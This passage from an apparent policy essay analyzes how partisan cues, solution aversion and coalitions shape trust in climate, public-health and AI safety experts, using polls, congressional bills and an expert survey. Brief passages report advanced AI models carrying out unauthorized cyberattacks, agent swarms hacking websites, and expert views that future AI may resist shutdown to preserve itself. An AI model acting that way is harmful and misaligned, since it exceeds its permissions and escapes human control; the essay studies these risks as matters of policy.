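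| Remedy that participants read about | Republicans who accepted the climate claim |
|---|---|
| Free market | 55% |
| Government regulation | 22% |

The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers, but liberals reacted similarly in a study about violent home break-ins. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

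The climate result is striking because both versions made the same claim about temperature and no scientist had behaved differently. But each experiment had just 120 to 188 participants, so probably only a few dozen Republicans read each version. Some may also have used the temperature question to express dislike of the remedy. The 33-point difference is therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is outside the laboratory.

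Solution aversion predicts that people who disliked pandemic closures would rate the virus as less dangerous, whatever epidemiologists told them. It also seems to predict that Republicans would be comfortable with vaccines, which private companies made and sold. Yet by February 2024 Republicans were 27 points less likely than Democrats to have had an updated COVID-19 shot, according to Mills and St. Clair. The share of Republicans with a positive view of the drug industry fell from 45% in 2020 to 13% in 2023. Vaccine mandates may explain some of this, but a preference for free markets cannot explain hostility to drug companies.

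Party leaders can also change which remedies their voters dislike. In 2008 the Republican nominee for president campaigned for cap-and-trade, but within two years supporting such policies had become a liability in Republican primaries. Economists often recommend a carbon tax because it relies on prices instead of detailed rules. But when Washington State voted on one in 2016, only 40.8% supported it, and ProMarket's *Why American Voters Are Still Not Ready to Support Carbon Taxes* (2019) concludes that the tax was still a liberal cause. Solution aversion may be strongest when a party has already told its voters that a remedy is the other party's policy.

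The prediction for AI is less clear. A Republican who reads that the remedy for dangerous AI is a federal license might consider AI less dangerous than one who reads that the remedy is better security at private companies. A Democrat might react the same way to a proposal to exempt AI companies from antitrust law so that they could agree to slow down. But many conservatives dislike technology companies, which a license would restrict. In one survey that Mills and St. Clair cite, people who called themselves extremely conservative were the most likely to have no trust at all in those companies' research. Such a voter might welcome a license as a limit on Silicon Valley, as the Republican senator Josh Hawley did in 2023, or reject it as a limit on business.

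### A license for home robots

A hypothetical case shows how the three processes can combine. Suppose a new Home Robot Institute, staffed by engineers, finds that household robots sometimes injure people. It asks Congress to require every company that sells the robots to get a federal license. There are 100 Republican and 100 Democratic voters, and 60 in each party think the robots are dangerous.

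Democratic leaders adopt the proposal and Republican leaders oppose it. Among voters who follow politics closely, 12 Republicans stop believing the robots are dangerous and 12 Democrats start believing it. News coverage then turns to the license, which would raise prices and require federal inspections. Eight more Republicans who dislike regulation decide the injuries must be rare. Finally, five Republican graduates who trust the engineers become Democrats, and five Democrats without degrees who find the Institute condescending become Republicans.

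| Stage | Republicans who think the robots are dangerous | Democrats who think so | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| After party leaders take sides | 48 | 72 | 24 |
| After coverage of the license | 40 | 72 | 32 |
| After some voters change parties | 35 | 77 | 42 |

The engineers published the same findings throughout. A Republican president elected afterward would have little reason to keep taking the Institute's advice, and few Republican voters would object if the president stopped.

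If Republican leaders had adopted the proposal first, the party cues would have worked in the other direction. Some Republicans would still have disliked the license, and graduates would still have been more likely to trust the engineers, so the final gap would probably have been smaller. A party already suspicious of regulation and graduates is also less likely to adopt such a proposal, so the order in which the parties take sides isn't purely chance.

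### Fields that stayed bipartisan

This view does not easily explain why some experts lose influence while similar experts keep it. Structural engineers have degrees, and the building codes they help write impose costs, yet neither party treats them as opponents. Environmental scientists were once in the same position. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, recalls that the Senate passed the 1970 Clean Air Act amendments unanimously. In 1990 the House passed further amendments by 401 votes to 25. One cosponsor was Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who in 2015 brought a snowball onto the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming.

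Deborah Guber argues that public support for environmental protection was wide but shallow. In the early 1970s voters cared so much about pollution that politicians had little to gain by opposing new laws. As public attention faded and the costs became clearer, politicians went back to doing what their party's factions wanted. Mills and St. Clair add that people mainly distrust science that powerful institutions use to change how they live, which would explain why climate science and vaccines are divisive but astronomy isn't.

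These answers are reasonable, but they don't fully meet the objection. Building codes also give experts power over people's lives, yet they stay out of party politics, perhaps because no important group in either coalition has made opposing them a condition of its support. That explanation fits Zaller's later work, but it is easier to tell whether a group has set such a condition after a dispute has started than before. Hopkins expects disputes like those over climate change and COVID-19 to arise on other issues, but gives no rule for predicting which ones.

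### Do leaders lead?

Party leaders may also be following their voters. Zaller conceded in 2012 that his original theory had neglected opinions that politicians anticipate but polls don't yet show. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy told a journalist that the United States could not hold on in Vietnam, but that voters would not re-elect him if he let the communists take it. A leader in that position gives voters the cue they already want. Grossmann and Hopkins also think that popular feeling drives much of the conflict over culture and expertise. Hopkins describes Donald Trump as both a cause and a consequence of the realignment, because white voters without degrees were moving toward Republicans before he ran.

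Zaller also takes seriously the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that voters often repeat their party's position without basing their votes on it. If so, a party's voters may say they distrust an expert community without demanding that anyone dismantle its work, but they are also unlikely to punish a president who does. This gives leaders, and the activists they depend on, considerable freedom to decide which experts to keep.

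### Whether the view excuses too much

If experts would have lost influence through party politics anyway, nobody seems responsible for the loss. Experts could dismiss the harm done by long school closures as irrelevant to it, and companies that funded doubt about climate science could say that Republicans would have rejected the science without them.

Supporters of this view can still hold both policy demanders and experts responsible. Policy demanders are people who choose to press a party for something, so the theory leaves them responsible for what they ask for. Mills and St. Clair advise scientific organizations to stop endorsing presidential candidates, recruit more religious and conservative scientists, and give the public more say in policy. They cite Christians who objected to COVID-19 vaccines because of the use of fetal cell lines. Some media organizations treated the objection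 as a factual error, when they could have acknowledged the moral question and supplied accurate information.

Mills and St. Clair think reform has worked before. In the 1970s, after a backlash against federal science, Congress increased its oversight and the agencies made their procedures for awarding grants more consistent. For decades afterward, members of both parties had fairly high trust in science, though that doesn't prove the reforms caused it.

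Their advice is hard to reconcile with the claim that experts' conduct hardly matters. If avoiding endorsements and listening to religious objectors would help restore trust, failing to do so must have reduced it. A more defensible version of the view is that experts' conduct affects how much trust they lose, while party coalitions largely determine which voters stop trusting them.

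## The view that AI safety was overruled without being polarized

A fourth view is that a new president overruled AI safety experts because he wanted a different policy, and that his party had not turned against them as the earlier explanations suggest. This would make the comparison with climate scientists and health officials misleading. Many Republican voters already distrusted those two groups by the time the Trump administration repealed the endangerment finding and cut the vaccine schedule, but AI safety had no such history in January 2025.

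If the government merely overruled AI safety experts, new evidence or a serious accident could restore their influence under the same president. But if Republicans regard them as opponents, they may have to wait for a Democratic president.

The view has four premises. First, the 2025 reversal came from a new administration with a different industrial policy, before voters or parties had settled positions. Second, foreign governments led by other parties made similar changes. Third, Americans disagree about AI within both parties rather than between them. Fourth, AI safety experts disagree among themselves, and many work for the companies they warn about, so there was less of a consensus to reject.

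### What the parties had decided by January 2025

Congress had not divided over AI when Trump won the 2024 election. That year House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force on AI. At the end of the year the task force published a 253-page report with 85 recommendations, which all 24 members supported, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS. Republicans had promised in their platform months earlier to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, but House Republicans were still working with Democrats.

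Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman from Rhode Island, told NOTUS that much of this cooperation ended after Trump chose a hands-off approach at the start of his term. If he is right, the president reversed AI policy before Congress divided over it. Climate followed the opposite order, with the parties in Congress far apart for more than 15 years before EPA repealed the endangerment finding.

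The premise is therefore largely right about Congress, but a party's leaders can bring about a partisan reversal on their own, even when Congress and voters aren't divided. Republican leaders had already called Biden's order left-wing in their 2024 platform. Industrial policy explains why Trump wanted fewer rules for AI companies, but not why his officials associated safety standards with censorship.

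Trump's language has since become more partisan. In September 2026, after people at the leading AI companies warned about their own products, he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. He compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### Britain and France

Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute, and France turned against strict rules for general-purpose models. France is the better evidence that AI safety was overruled without being polarized, because its turn began before Trump's election. Britain renamed the institute three days after Vance's speech in Paris and may have been responding partly to Washington.

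But retreats abroad for commercial or diplomatic reasons don't show that the American retreat had the same causes. An issue can also still be partisan when a sympathetic party retreats on it. In Canada, a Liberal government introduced a consumer carbon tax in 2019, and a later Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, ended it in 2025 after Conservatives had campaigned against it for years.

### A 99–1 vote on state AI laws

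The best-known evidence for a divide inside the parties is a Senate vote of July 1, 2025. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on most state and local AI regulation into that year's budget bill, and Ted Cruz championed the ban in the Senate. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed removing it, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. Senators then split almost entirely along party lines on the rest of the bill, which passed by 51 votes to 50 with Vance breaking the tie, as Inside Privacy recounts.

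But senators had many reasons to reject the ban that were unrelated to catastrophic risk. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and feared the ban would put popular internet grants at risk. Blackburn agreed to a weaker version with Cruz, then changed her mind. In a statement to MeriTalk, she said it could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Cantwell's examples, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, were robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

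Senators also agreed less than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove the provision he had promoted, presumably because it was certain to fail. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

### Bills with sponsors from both parties

Several later bills dealt directly with catastrophic risk. The table summarizes five proposals before Congress in September 2026, as described in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and Basu's *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026).

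| Main sponsors | What the proposal would do |
|---|---|
| Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI and assess risks, including loss of control |
| Senators John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them |
| Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require large developers to publish safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years |
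| Representatives Nathaniel Moran (Republican) and Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Senator Bernie Sanders (independent) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with prison terms of up to 20 years |

Support for AI safety legislation extended beyond Republican rebels to Thune, the Senate majority leader. Other Republicans disagreed openly with Trump. Tillis rejected the word "hoax", although he wanted the industry to write the first rules itself. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that AI development must slow down.

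Democrats were divided too. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI rejected Trahan and Obernolte's draft the day it was released in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), labor groups, civil liberties groups and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on AI safety, opposed overriding state laws. But in September Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing about AI.

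Sanders proposed that the federal government take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, and within days Trump said he would discuss government stakes with them. Their similar positions on ownership are weak evidence that AI safety was not polarized, because a politician can want the public to share in AI's profits without worrying that anyone will lose control of it.

### The talks that stalled in September 2026

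The company insiders' warnings gave these bills new momentum. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on theirs, citing swarms of AI agents that had hacked public websites. Senate negotiators considered imposing a "duty of care" on AI companies, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the government could also have blocked unsafe models and that federal law would have overridden state AI laws.

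Negotiators disagreed about how far to go. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not in the talks at that point, but she opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Republicans wanted AI companies to help shape any standard.

*As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a six-week recess until members had passed safeguards. Johnson signaled that the House would not act before the election. He argued that the companies could police themselves and that the country would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium. On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

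Democrats had no agreed plan either, so one party blocking the other does not fully explain the failure. But it shows that a bill can have sponsors from both parties and still lack the support to become law, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and then the president's signature. Trump opposed new restrictions on AI companies, which gave other Republicans a reason not to work on a bill he might veto.

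### A partisan pattern among members

NOTUS found a much clearer party divide than the list of bills suggests. In mid-2026 one of its editors, Anusha Mathur, collected public statements and bills from 256 members of Congress, including 134 Democrats and 118 Republicans. She classified each member as generally positive toward AI, generally critical or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15% took the opposite view from the majority.

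Mathur acknowledged that her method was subjective. Members did not answer a common set of questions, and she left out those who had said little about AI. She emailed every member to check her classifications and received ten interviews and 38 statements. The categories also combined different issues. A senator who wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure probably counted as positive, and a congressman who wanted to preserve state AI laws as critical. A Republican could want both more data centers and government testing of models for dangerous abilities, so the parties may be closer on AI safety than these figures suggest.

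The replies to her emails may be more informative than the totals. Many Democratic offices objected to the word "critical", and the changes left a dozen fewer Democrats in that category. Without those changes, the Democratic figure would have been about nine percentage points higher. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive. So by mid-2026, most Republicans were comfortable being known as supporters of AI, while many Democrats did not yet want to be seen as opposing it.

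### Democrats adopt the issue

Democrats grew bolder after winning both chambers of Congress in November. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question didn't separate fears about dangerous models from complaints about data centers, so it can't show how many voters cared about safety.

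AI soon became an issue in the contest to lead the new Senate majority. Popli (2026) reported in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* that Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, called for mandatory safeguards and for making companies liable for harm. In a public letter to both men on November 19, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, named affordability, accountability and AI safety as the party's three priorities before the next presidential election (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also proposed a Senate committee on AI, partly to help make Democrats "the party Americans trust" on the subject.

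That is a sensible electoral strategy and the clearest sign so far that AI safety could become a Democratic cause. It might win the experts more influence than they had under Biden, but it would also give a later Republican president more reason to see that influence as Democratic.

Democrats are still seeking Republican support, which they need because their Senate majority falls short of 60 votes and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen's plan begins with advancing bipartisan bills on AI safety, affordability and national security, and includes a joint committee of both parties.

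### Climate bills also had Republican sponsors

The history of climate policy suggests that bipartisan bills are a poor guide to whether an issue will stay bipartisan. Two decades after Hansen's testimony, limits on emissions still had prominent Republican supporters in Congress, such as John McCain and Lindsey Graham, but then lost nearly all of them.

AI safety has been a prominent national issue for only about four years. At the same stage, climate was still uncontroversial enough for the Senate to approve a UN treaty without a roll call. A near-unanimous vote like the one on state AI laws does not guarantee lasting agreement between the parties either, since they divided over climate in the decade after the Senate voted 95–0 against a Kyoto-style treaty.

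A better test is whether Republicans suffer politically for supporting AI safety, as Bob Inglis did when he lost his 2010 primary after backing a carbon tax. The Republicans who have disagreed with Trump on AI were mostly safe from such a defeat. Tillis was retiring, Rogers had already won his nomination, and Hawley does not face voters again until 2030. If a Republican facing a difficult primary votes for a strong AI safety bill and still wins, that will be much better evidence that AI safety is different.

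### How much the experts disagree

The fourth premise is right that the cases differ. Climate scientists had the IPCC, which gave governments an agreed account of the evidence, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether the main danger exists.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in AI. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. The table shows the share who agreed with each of five statements, and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

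| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
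| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The answers formed two clusters. One group of respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off and that will never have its own goals. The other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group tended to want AGI sooner.

Field suspects that much of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would also seek things such as its own survival, or had only heard of it. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are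 already worried have more reason to read about safety. When Field had participants read a short text, usually a warning about advanced technology, their opinions hardly changed.

The survey has serious limits. Only about 10% of those invited responded, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program in which Field did the study. Opinions may also have changed since the survey. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) notes that advanced models have now carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, which makes it harder to assume that people can always stop an AI that misbehaves.

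Even so, the experts agreed more than the premise suggests. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate them, at least a fifth seem to have believed both. A danger can be exaggerated and still deserve study. The experts' disagreement is a good argument against a ban on superintelligence, which makes sense only if the danger is grave, but a much weaker one against Biden's reporting rule, which was meant to find out how dangerous the models were.

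The disagreement among experts doesn't explain the reversal either, since Trump revoked Biden's order without asking for an assessment of it. The lack of consensus probably made the decision easier to defend, though. The administration didn't need to recruit dissenting experts, as the Energy Department did when it engaged five critics of mainstream climate science.

### Experts who work for AI companies

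Many AI safety experts work for the companies whose products they study. David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser by September 2026, argued that companies worried about the pace of development should simply slow themselves down. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they are spending so heavily, rather than because they fear their models.

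Sacks's proposal would do little if the danger comes from the whole industry, because a company that slowed down alone would mostly fall behind its competitors. But he has a point about credibility, since a warning is more convincing when the company issuing it has already sacrificed something. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but people usually trust a statement more when it could hurt the person making it.

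Politicians in both parties have responded by asking for outside checks on the companies' claims. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hickenlooper wants more third-party evaluation, and Van Hollen would require independent testing of the leading companies.

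## Do voters follow party leaders on expertise?

If Republican voters lost trust in a group of experts before Republican politicians turned on it, the experts' own conduct is a more likely cause than party strategy. The reverse order makes party strategy more likely. The order can rule out some explanations, though it can't prove a cause. Researchers can check it because pollsters have asked Democrats and Republicans some of the same questions for decades.

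### Twenty-five years of polls on warming

Since 2001 Gallup has asked Americans whether the rise in the Earth's temperature is due more to pollution from human activities or to natural changes. The table shows the share who chose human activities, as reported in Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026).

| Group | 2001 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 90% | +18 |
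| Independents | 59% | 65% | +6 |
| Republicans | 52% | 28% | −24 |
| Gap between the parties | 20 points | 62 points | +42 |

The gap grew by 42 points. Democrats account for 18 of those points, so explaining only Republican doubt leaves out more than 40% of the change.

In Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans blamed human activity for warming. Both figures are lower than Gallup's, probably because Pew also lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they aren't sure. The gap has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016, and the Republican share has not changed since then. Most of the partisan gap over the cause of warming therefore opened before Donald Trump became president.

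Democrats and Republicans are just as far apart on policy. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans in the same Pew survey wanted the federal government to do more about climate change, and that the gap has been at least 51 points for the decade Pew has been asking.

The share of Democrats who worry a great deal about global warming averaged 49% between 2009 and 2016 and has averaged 69% since 2017. The Republican average fell only from 15% to 11%, though the share reached a record low of 6% in 2026. Democrats might have been reacting against Trump, who took office in 2017. But the share of independents who worry a great deal rose by 16 points over the same period, and they have no party leader to follow, so events such as fires and heat waves may also have mattered.

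John Zaller's theory of party cues predicts that the best-informed partisans will disagree most. The prediction holds when education is used as a rough measure of attention to politics. Among Democrats, 90% of those with a postgraduate degree blame human activity for warming, compared with 63% of those with no more than a high school education. Among Republicans, the share is about one in five at every level of education. The gap between the parties is around 70 points among the most educated and a little over 40 among the least. Republicans with postgraduate degrees are also more likely than less educated Republicans to say that warming is natural (48% to 29%). If people simply learned the science at university, Republicans with postgraduate degrees would agree with climate scientists more than other Republicans do.

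The theory explains age differences less well. About 40% of Republicans under 30 blame human activity for climate change, but only 8% of those 65 and older do, even though both groups have the same party leaders. Younger Republicans may have heard fewer of the leaders' messages, because younger people usually pay less attention to politics, or they may have formed their views at school and kept them.

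### Who moved first on climate

Republican politicians began to shift on warming early. After their party won control of Congress in 1994, skeptics appeared at hearings on the subject about as often as other scientists did. Voters divided later and more slowly. In *A Cooling Climate for Change*, Guber (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party predicted concern about the environment steadily better over time, especially concern about warming. The divide seemed to appear only as people gained information and learned where their leaders stood.

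Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, the political scientists who doubt that organized campaigns reached many voters directly, have made the most detailed attempt to establish the order of events. In *Party Cues in the News* (2020), they combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a single measure of climate skepticism, with quarterly figures from 2001 to 2014 and a separate annual series starting in 1986. They then used a program to search news coverage for possible causes of skepticism, including messages from each party's politicians, and tested which of these changed along with public opinion.

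Researchers usually test which of two series leads the other with a method named after the economist Clive Granger. In its simplest form, they try to predict this quarter's skepticism from last quarter's figures:

skepticism now = a + b × (skepticism last quarter) + c × (Democratic messages last quarter)

Suppose a is 6, b is 0.8 and skepticism was 30% last quarter. Without news data, the forecast is 6 + 0.8 × 30, or 30%. If skepticism is regularly 32% after a quarter with many Democratic messages, then c is above zero and the messages help to predict skepticism. Researchers then test whether skepticism also predicts the messages.

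Merkley and Stecula found that changes in climate skepticism, including among Republican voters, were associated with messages from party leaders, and most strongly with messages from Democrats. They conclude that prominent Democrats caused a backlash. This would explain how Republican voters could become more skeptical even while their party's 2008 nominee, John McCain, was campaigning for limits on emissions.

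Other researchers have used similar evidence to blame Republicans. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network also finds that partisan statements affected the public's worry about climate change more than anything else did. It reports that worry declined after Republicans began questioning the seriousness of the problem in 2007, rose briefly during the Democrats' push for a climate law in 2009, and collapsed when Republicans campaigned against the proposal. The studies measured different things, since a person can accept that humans cause warming without worrying about it.

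Both have the same weaknesses:

- They have few data points. Fourteen years contain only 56 quarters, and the annual series has 29 figures.
- Democrats and Republicans tend to talk about climate change in the same months, so it is hard to separate their effects.
- Something else may have moved both the news and the polls. In Gallup's series, belief in a human cause reached its low point, 50%, in 2010. The fight over the cap-and-trade bill had just taken place, but so had a severe recession. In November 2009 someone had also published emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, which critics read as proof of misconduct. Later inquiries found no fraud.
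- Politicians may anticipate what voters are about to think. A senator who expects a backlash and speaks out early will appear to have caused it.
- National averages can't distinguish Republicans who became skeptical from skeptics who became Republicans.

Merkley and Stecula addressed some of these problems by showing party cues to 3,000 Americans in an experiment. Because the researchers controlled who saw which cue, neither the economy nor a politician's foresight could explain the differences between groups. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and are not typical voters. They had also heard politicians argue about climate change for years, so the experiment can't recreate the period when the parties first took sides.

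Cues may also be weaker in daily life than in experiments. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, tested the signals about party positions that appear in real news coverage and found that most people barely changed their views on policy. This counts against the idea that voters change their minds whenever a leader speaks, though small effects could still add up over 20 years.

### Why evolution is a useful comparison

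In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) tested whether conservatives doubt climate scientists because they distrust science in general. He compared climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. How much political news conservatives followed was perhaps the best predictor of their doubts about climate change, but had no bearing on their doubts about evolution. Attentive conservatives therefore doubted the specific finding that politicians on their own side disputed, rather than science in general. Doubts about evolution probably come from churches and families, whose messages stay the same from one election to the next.

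Michael Tesler also found that in the 1990s, before the news media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. Among the countries he compared, the United States was the only one where interest in politics went with both more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

In a survey experiment, Tesler found signs that Americans would doubt human-caused warming less if more Republicans in Congress accepted it. Growing agreement in Congress about evolution would have no similar effect. The warming result suggests that people also listen to their own party's leaders, while Merkley and Stecula emphasize the other party's.

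The 1990s comparison is the best evidence that leaders moved first on climate. The conservatives who followed the subject most closely trusted the scientists until politicians divided, and then became the most skeptical group. If scientists had lost conservatives through their own conduct, these conservatives should have noticed early. Scientists' conduct may still have had an effect, but it would have to have appeared mainly among people who followed political news, and mainly in the United States.

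### Trust in the CDC since 2020

Trust in public-health authorities changed much faster. In 2020, 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC for information about the coronavirus, according to KFF's *Trust and Confidence in the CDC Remain at Low Point* (2026). KFF, a health policy research organization, later asked about vaccines instead, so the earlier and later figures are not strictly comparable. But the change in wording can't explain a fall of about 50 points among Republicans, to around 40% by 2023. In September of that year, 88% of Democrats still trusted the CDC.

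The share of Democrats who trusted the agency on vaccines then fell to 64% by September 2025 and 55% by January 2026, while the share of Republicans stayed at about four in ten. KFF (2026), in a dashboard updated in July, dates the decline among Democrats to Trump's reelection and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s confirmation as health secretary.

The timing of Republicans' loss of confidence in scientists doesn't favor one explanation. Their confidence fell most, by 22 percentage points, between April 2020 and December 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' confidence in scientists*. During those 20 months, officials closed schools, changed their advice on masks and overstated how well vaccines stopped infection, while Republican politicians began attacking health officials. A Republican who lost confidence then could have been reacting to a closed school, to Trump's criticism of Anthony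 Fauci, or to both. Republicans' confidence has been fairly steady since 2021.

In KFF's polls, Republicans have not regained their trust in the CDC since a Republican president replaced its leadership. They should have if they only followed their leaders, as a simple version of the party-cue theory holds. About six in ten Republicans trust Kennedy or Trump for health information, according to the dashboard, but only 43% trust the CDC on vaccines. Leaders who spent years calling an agency corrupt may not be able to restore its reputation by taking it over.

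### Two polls that seem to disagree

Polls about the CDC taken within three months of each other produced very different results. KFF (2026) surveyed 1,426 adults in January, and *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, surveyed 2,205 in late March. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* reports a third poll, from Axios and Ipsos in early March.

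| Poll in 2026 | What people were judging | Democrats who trusted it | Republicans who trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, January | The CDC as a source of reliable information about vaccines | 55% | 43% |
| Axios and Ipsos, early March | The CDC | 66% | 63% |
| Harvard and de Beaumont, March 19 to April 1 | The CDC's recommendations to improve health | 34% | 67% |

Chance doesn't explain the difference between the KFF and Harvard polls. KFF gives a margin of error of 6 points for each party, so the margin for the gap between the parties is the square root of 6² + 6², or about 8.5 points. KFF's 12-point Democratic lead could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 21 points, but it could not be the 33-point Republican lead in the Harvard poll. A sudden change of opinion is also unlikely, since Democrats would have had to lose half their trust in the CDC during March.

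The subject of the question probably explains part of the difference. Vaccines are the part of the CDC's work that many Republicans like least. When asked about health in general, they may think of other things the government has done. In the Harvard poll, for example, 83% of Republicans supported the new dietary guidelines, though other agencies are responsible for those. "Recommendations" may also remind people of the officials who make them, and "reliable information" of the agency's scientists and statistics.

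The order of the questions probably mattered as well. Harvard's interviewers first asked people to remember how much they had trusted the CDC before Trump took office, then whether the new leaders he had appointed made them trust the health agencies more or less. Only then did they ask about trust in the CDC today, so a Democrat who had just thought about Trump twice was in effect rating his administration. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center and was not involved in the poll, told PBS that this order makes partisan answers more likely (Grabenstein, 2026, *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*).

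The two polls also define party supporters differently. Harvard includes people who lean toward a party, while KFF lists independents as a large separate group. This could move the figures by a few points but is unlikely to reverse them.

KFF's poll is the better guide to whether people would believe the CDC about a vaccine, and Harvard's is the better guide to how they feel about an agency under this president. Democrats' trust fell in all three polls, by 9 points in four months in KFF's, by 15 in nine months in the Axios and Ipsos poll, and by 58 in a year in Harvard's. Republicans' trust changed by 6 points or less in each.

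### The agency and the profession

Harvard asked the same people about other sources of health advice. The table combines those who trusted each source "a great deal" or "somewhat".

| Source of health recommendations | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 92% | 91% |
| Doctors | 91% | 89% |
| University scientists and researchers | 87% | 69% |
| Professional groups such as the American Medical Association | 86% | 74% |
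| Local health department | 77% | 66% |
| State health department | 70% | 63% |
| Surgeon General | 47% | 73% |
| National Institutes of Health | 39% | 69% |
| Food and Drug Administration | 37% | 71% |
| CDC | 34% | 67% |

Democrats trusted university scientists more than Republicans did and trusted the federal agencies that employ and fund scientists far less. They rated three federal agencies almost equally badly, although the agencies do different work and the vaccine schedule is mainly the CDC's responsibility. The similar ratings look like a judgment on the administration. Question order may exaggerate the contrast, because the questions about the agencies came right after those about Trump.

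In KFF's January poll, 80% of Democrats who had heard about the cuts to the childhood vaccine schedule said they now trusted the health agencies less. The polls can't show whether these Democrats were following their party or the medical associations that opposed the cuts, but most Democrats still trusted the medical profession.

Republicans trust doctors and nurses about as much as Democrats do, and in Pew's latest survey 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 90% of Democrats. But Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) describes an earlier Pew survey in which only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates, compared with 67% of Democrats. If the two surveys are comparable, a large group of Republicans trusts scientists but wants them to stay out of policy. A president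 could then reduce experts' influence without offending these voters, and restoring public trust would not by itself restore that influence.

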